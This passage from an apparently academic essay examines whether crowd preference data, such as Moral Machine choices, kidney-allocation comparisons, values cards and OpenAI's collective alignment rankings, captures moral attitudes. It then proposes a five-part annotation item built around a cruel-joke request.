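Some evidence suggests that respondents did not simply favor people like themselves. Awad and colleagues divided the 492,921 visitors who completed a survey into two groups by each of six characteristics, such as gender, age and income, and the nine preferences had the same direction in every group. Men, for example, preferred to spare women over men, though less strongly than women did. The result for age is harder to interpret, since the older group of visitors may still have been much younger than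 the elderly pedestrians on the screen.

These comparisons are also between different people, whereas Hare's test requires one person to judge the same case from both positions. The website never asked a visitor who chose to sacrifice an elderly man whether she would accept the same decision if she were the man.

The word "preferable" creates a further difficulty. In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving proposed a rule against any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with the visitors' preference for the young. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers need not follow public opinion here, but should expect a backlash when a car kills a child. A person could consistently hope that the child survives and still think it wrong for a manufacturer to program cars to value people by age. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar criticism of applied alignment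 methods, which they think confuse judgements about a particular norm with all-things-considered preferences.

### Turning choices into votes

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed to let the visitors' choices decide what a car does. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model of each voter's preferences to her choices.
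3. Combine the voters' models into one.
4. When a car faces an accident, use the combined model to predict how the voters would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule.

The car would take the last step only if it could not avoid the accident and the law did not settle what to do.

Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 each, which is few for estimating even nine separate weights. Their Thurstone-Mosteller model resembles the Bradley-Terry model. Each outcome has a score, a weighted sum of its features. The voter's impression of the outcome follows a bell curve centered on that score, and she picks the outcome that makes the better impression. When one score is 0.67 higher than another, she picks the higher-scoring outcome 75% of the time.

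They also proved a theorem about voting rules that treat all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and under which an outcome never does worse by rising in someone's ranking. Under this model, any such rule accepts the outcome with the highest score in the combined model, so nobody has to choose between these rules. The vote therefore amounts to picking the highest score, much as RLHF does with a reward model.

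*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to benchmarks that measure how close a system's decisions come to such survey data, because they treat the data as a proxy for moral facts. Noothigattu and colleagues could answer that they turned to public opinion because there is no agreement on the true principles. Expressivists need not side with them, even though expressivists do not think that moral judgements describe facts. "Most voters favour sparing the young" only reports attitudes, and a person can accept it while disapproving of the policy.

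Noothigattu and colleagues also quote Vincent Conitzer and others, who hope that combining many people's views will cancel out individuals' moral mistakes. This can work for mistakes that differ from person to person, but averaging would not remove a prejudice that most voters share, perhaps one against homeless people.

Researchers still use the data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model with 24 moral features to each country's choices and treats 137 countries as voters. In its simulated dilemmas, each country votes for the outcome its model scores higher, even if the difference is small. The vote of a country whose people split 51 to 49 therefore counts the same as that of a unanimous country, and so does the vote of a country whose people were mostly guessing.

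### Who should get the kidney

Kidney exchange programmes let patients swap donors when their own willing donor's kidney does not suit them. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a study in which Freedman and others asked 289 online workers to compare eight simplified types of patient. Freedman's team fitted a weight to each type and used the weights to break ties between sets of swaps that would help the same number of patients.

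Noothigattu and colleagues object that these weights measure how often people prefer a patient, not how much society gains by treating that patient. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's weight is nine times the old patient's, even if those who prefer the young patient think the difference between the two is very small.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, studied whether people give the same answers on different days when asked which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the first study, the patients differed in the decades of life they would gain, their number of children, their past drinking and their past crimes. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the operation, and obesity.

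Boerstler and colleagues consider these choices moral because they affect harm to patients, involve features that people often regard as morally important, and answer a question about who *should* get the kidney. The case is stronger than it is for the Moral Machine, since asking who should get the kidney is asking for more than a preference. But it does not establish the attitude behind a particular answer. A participant who passes over the more obese patient may think the other patient deserves the kidney more, believe the operation is more likely to fail, or dislike fat people.

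### Whether people repeat their answers

Each participant could attend up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons over two weeks. Six comparisons recurred in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order on the screen. The researchers designed three of these to be easy and three to be controversial. They analysed only people who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 of 30 in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second. The table shows how often people departed from their usual choice.

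| Study | People analysed | Easy comparisons | Controversial comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19 | 0.5–1.0% | 4.7–10.3% |
| Second | 52 | 0.4–1.0% | 12.1–14.2% |

The paper's abstract gives a somewhat higher range, about 10–18%, for controversial comparisons. Even at these higher rates, people were far from answering at random. The second study repeated each comparison up to 20 times, and a person who tossed a coin each time would depart from their more frequent choice about 41% of the time.

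The averages could hide a few people who were guessing. If a third of the participants answered at random and the rest never changed their answers, the average would also be about 14%. Individuals' stability on the controversial comparisons ranged from 50%, the lowest the measure allows, to 100%. Only 5 of the 52 people answered all six comparisons the same way every time.

Careless clicking does not seem to explain the changes. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Answers that differed from a person's usual choice also took 1.4 to 4.6 seconds longer on average than the others.

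Boerstler and colleagues found better support for the idea that people change their answers when the options are close. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. On the controversial comparisons, people answered more consistently when the gap was larger (a correlation of 0.43). This test is slightly circular, because the researchers seem to have fitted the weights to all the choices, including the repeated ones, so a person who always chose Patient A would tend to get weights that favour Patient A.

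A changed answer therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a non-attitude. A person may have stable moral attitudes, here towards years of life and time on the waiting list, but no settled way of weighing them against each other. The annotator who gave the same answer about Kanye West two different scores was in the same position.

Close calls create a problem for active learning, in which a program chooses each new question to learn as much as possible from the answer. The most informative questions are often those whose answers the program cannot yet predict, and people may answer these least consistently. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* concludes that researchers should consider how much people's answers are likely to vary before using active learning.

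Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, not much higher than the 73.4% for models of different people. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the models used to compare different people each learned from all of a person's sessions. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person arises because 60 choices are too few to fit a model precisely. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule with perfect consistency, their session models agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. So perhaps 9 points of the disagreement reflect real inconsistency, and the rest comes from the small amount of data.

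### Changes of mind and noise

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with more people and eight patient features. They analysed the 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time. Answers were most stable when one patient was better on seven of the eight features, and again less stable on close comparisons. The researchers estimated the gap between patients only from comparisons they had not repeated, which removes the circularity of measuring closeness and stability from the same answers.

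They then divided people at the median on two measures: how steadily they answered the repeated comparisons, and how similar their models were from session to session. The 147 people above the median on both relied on few features, and on fewer as time went on. The 153 below the median on both used many features and kept changing the weights. A neural network trained on one person's choices mispredicted that person's other choices 16 percentage points more often in the unsteady group than in the steady one. Some difference was inevitable, since nobody can predict answers that change at random. A median split also labels about half the people unstable, however steady the whole sample is.

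Keswani and colleagues are most interested in why people's answers change. Someone who starts out using eight features and ends up using two may have learned what she cares about, in which case a developer should use her later answers. Or she may be tired, in which case the earlier answers are better. They conclude that even repeated choices cannot separate these explanations, and they call for data on people's reasons. Repeating a question can therefore show that an attitude lasts, but a changed answer is ambiguous, because people also revise their moral views on reflection.

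### What a person attends to

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked people for reasons instead of choices. They argue that it is hard to see which values an annotation in an RLHF dataset represents. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. If you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, you may want it to be open and to allow an intimate conversation. Only intimacy is a value in their sense, because you care about it for its own sake.

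Their method has these steps:

1. A participant picks a case. One is a Christian girl who asks a chatbot what to do about an abortion she is considering. Another is a parent whose son will not do his homework.
2. GPT-4 interviews her about what she would pay attention to in answering. If she replies with a slogan, it asks what good the slogan protects, or for a time when she acted on it.
3. GPT-4 leaves out criteria that are only means to something else and writes a "values card", with a title and a list of what she attends to. She edits it until she is satisfied.
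4. She reads three stories, also by GPT-4, about a fictional person who moves from one participant's value to another's, and says whether the person became wiser.
5. If most people who judge a transition call it a gain in wisdom, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one for that type of situation. The cards and arrows form the moral graph.

On their definition, a new value is wiser than an old one if someone who learns to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one in that situation. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one or balance it against something else. The cards can also separate values that share a name. Under "honesty", one card is about doubts about one's evidence, another is about how a listener may misunderstand, and a third is about whether one's words feel true to oneself.

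The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle, where following the arrows leads back to the start. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair position in the graph.

The graph comes closer than any click to meeting two of the philosophers' criteria. When a participant approves her card, she endorses what she attends to, which resembles wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves her, as Frankfurt describes. When she judges one value wiser than another, she does something like Sen's ranking of rankings.

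However, the method does not separate moral values from others. For example, a person who cares about intimate conversation has no complaint against a stranger who prefers noisy restaurants. The method may also remove part of what makes some attitudes moral. Klingefjord and colleagues treat "Abortion is Murder" as an ideological statement, and the interview leads people from such slogans to something more personal, such as helping the girl find a wise adviser. For Stevenson and Gibbard, the demand that other people not have abortions, or resentment of those who do, is central to the moral attitude. A participant may truthfully say that her card expresses what she cares about, even though it omits what she thinks others must not do.

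GPT-4 also contributed to the agreement. It proposed which values might improve on which, and the researchers prompted it to write each story as a gain in wisdom, so the scarcity of circles may reflect the model's ordering as well as the participants'. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. A researcher could test this by having GPT-4 write equally persuasive stories in both directions and showing each to different participants.

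Participants chose values that others had written for the same case 38.2% of the time and values written for different cases 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, but the rates would also be this close if the values were worded so generally that they suited almost any conversation.

### Ranking answers and explaining why

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) combines comparisons with reasons. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four responses by their own preference, explained the ranking, scored a list of criteria that others had written, and wrote criteria of their own. One response came from GPT-4o, and the other three represented different realistic opinions about how to answer. The responses therefore differed more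 in values than most pairs in ordinary datasets do, so style probably decided fewer of the rankings.

OpenAI compared these views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It had a version of GPT-5 rank the same responses by applying the document, and people agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. If the 80% counts pairs of responses, guessing would give 50%. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the model had already learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

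The explanations helped OpenAI turn rankings into rules. In one procedure, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes to the document, and a model judged whether people's explanations supported each change, opposed it or did not address it. But OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so it only inferred their endorsement. Participants also judged each behaviour in isolation, so in OpenAI's example, someone might rank a reply containing erotica without considering the safety of children.

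OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were not feasible. The participants lacked authority in Coyne's sense because their answers did not bind the company. Their answers gave OpenAI evidence about public opinion that it could weigh against its other concerns. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

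### Reasons made up afterwards

People asked for their reasons may invent them. Haidt's students condemned the stories first and looked for reasons when the researchers pressed them. An annotator who rejected the cruel joke because it bored her may, when asked, say that it was unkind, because that sounds like a better reason.

Keswani and colleagues asked people who had finished all five sessions to rank the patient features by importance and describe their strategy. These reports deviated from the weights fitted to their choices. The participants may have described themselves inaccurately, or the model may be wrong about how they decide, since it assumes that everyone adds up weighted features.

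The objection is weaker when reasons are used as evidence of what someone now thinks than when they are used to explain a past choice. Suppose the bored annotator says the joke was unkind and, after saying so, comes to sincerely disapprove of it. Her reason is not why she clicked, but for an expressivist it expresses a moral attitude she now has. To find out whether the reason is sincere, a researcher needs to see whether it guides her later choices.

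### The cruel joke in five parts

A developer could build this test into the preference data. For the cruel joke, the item would have five parts:

1. The choice. "Which response should the chatbot give?" The annotator may also answer that she has no view.
2. A role-swapped twin. After several unrelated items, she learns that the joke is now about her, that the user dislikes her, and that she is as sensitive about its subject as the colleague was. She chooses again.
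3. A moral conviction item. She rates from 1 to 5 how far her original choice rests on her beliefs about right and wrong.
4. An endorsement question. "Do you stand by what moved you to choose as you did, or do you wish that something else had?"
5. A later repeat. Two weeks afterwards she sees a similar request about another colleague, with a new joke that is as cruel and as funny as the old one.

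The wording of the choice matters. A rater asked "Which do you prefer?" may answer by reporting which response amused her. Asking which response the chatbot should give directs her attention to how it ought to behave, though she may still answer based on taste or company policy.

The twin applies Hare's role reversal and mainly tests annotators who pick the joke. An annotator who merely finds the joke stale will pick the refusal in both the original comparison and the twin. The repeat uses a new joke that is not stale, so it separates her from an annotator who disapproves of the joke.

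A low conviction rating suggests that an annotator's choice reflects taste, prudence or obedience. A high rating suggests that she regards her attitude as moral, whichever response she picked. The endorsement question identifies an annotator who laughed and wishes she hadn't, but not why she wishes that. The table gives the answers we would expect from seven imaginary annotators.

| What moves the annotator | Choice | Twin | Conviction | Endorsement | Repeat |
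|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks it wrong to humiliate a colleague | Refusal | Refusal | 5 | Stands by it | Refusal |
| She has heard the joke before | Refusal | Refusal | 1 | Stands by it | Joke |
| Her instructions tell her to reject demeaning content | Refusal | Refusal | 1 | Stands by it | Refusal |
| She thinks it wrong for chatbots to refuse adults | Joke | Joke | 5 | Stands by it | Joke |
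| She enjoys jokes at other people's expense | Joke | Refusal | 1 | Stands by it | Joke |
| She laughs, and wishes that she had not | Joke | Refusal | 2 | Wishes otherwise | Either |
| She has no settled view | Either | Either | 2 or 3 | Not sure | Either |

Only the conviction rating distinguishes the annotator who disapproves of humiliation from the one who is only following her instructions. If annotators exaggerate how moral their motives are, the two will give similar answers, and the developer would need to add Turiel's question about rules. The apostrophe stickler would also pass the equivalent item about punctuation, unless she admitted that her conviction was not a moral one.

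A single repeat is not enough to classify an individual. Suppose an annotator picks the refusal 86% of the time, about as consistent as people were on the controversial kidney comparisons. Her two answers will differ about 24% of the time, even though her attitude has not changed. With five cruel requests instead of one, she would pick the refusal at least four times in about 85% of cases, while someone choosing at random would do so in about 19%. The developer could make this practical by giving the full item to a sample of annotators and the ordinary comparison to the rest.

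The questions may also change the attitudes they measure. An annotator who has rated her choice as a matter of right and wrong may pick the refusal again two weeks later to be consistent with her rating. To check this, the developer could leave out the conviction and endorsement questions for a random half of the sample. If that half repeats its choices just as often, the questions probably did not make the choices steadier. If it repeats them less often, some annotators may have formed a moral view of the joke because they were asked for one.
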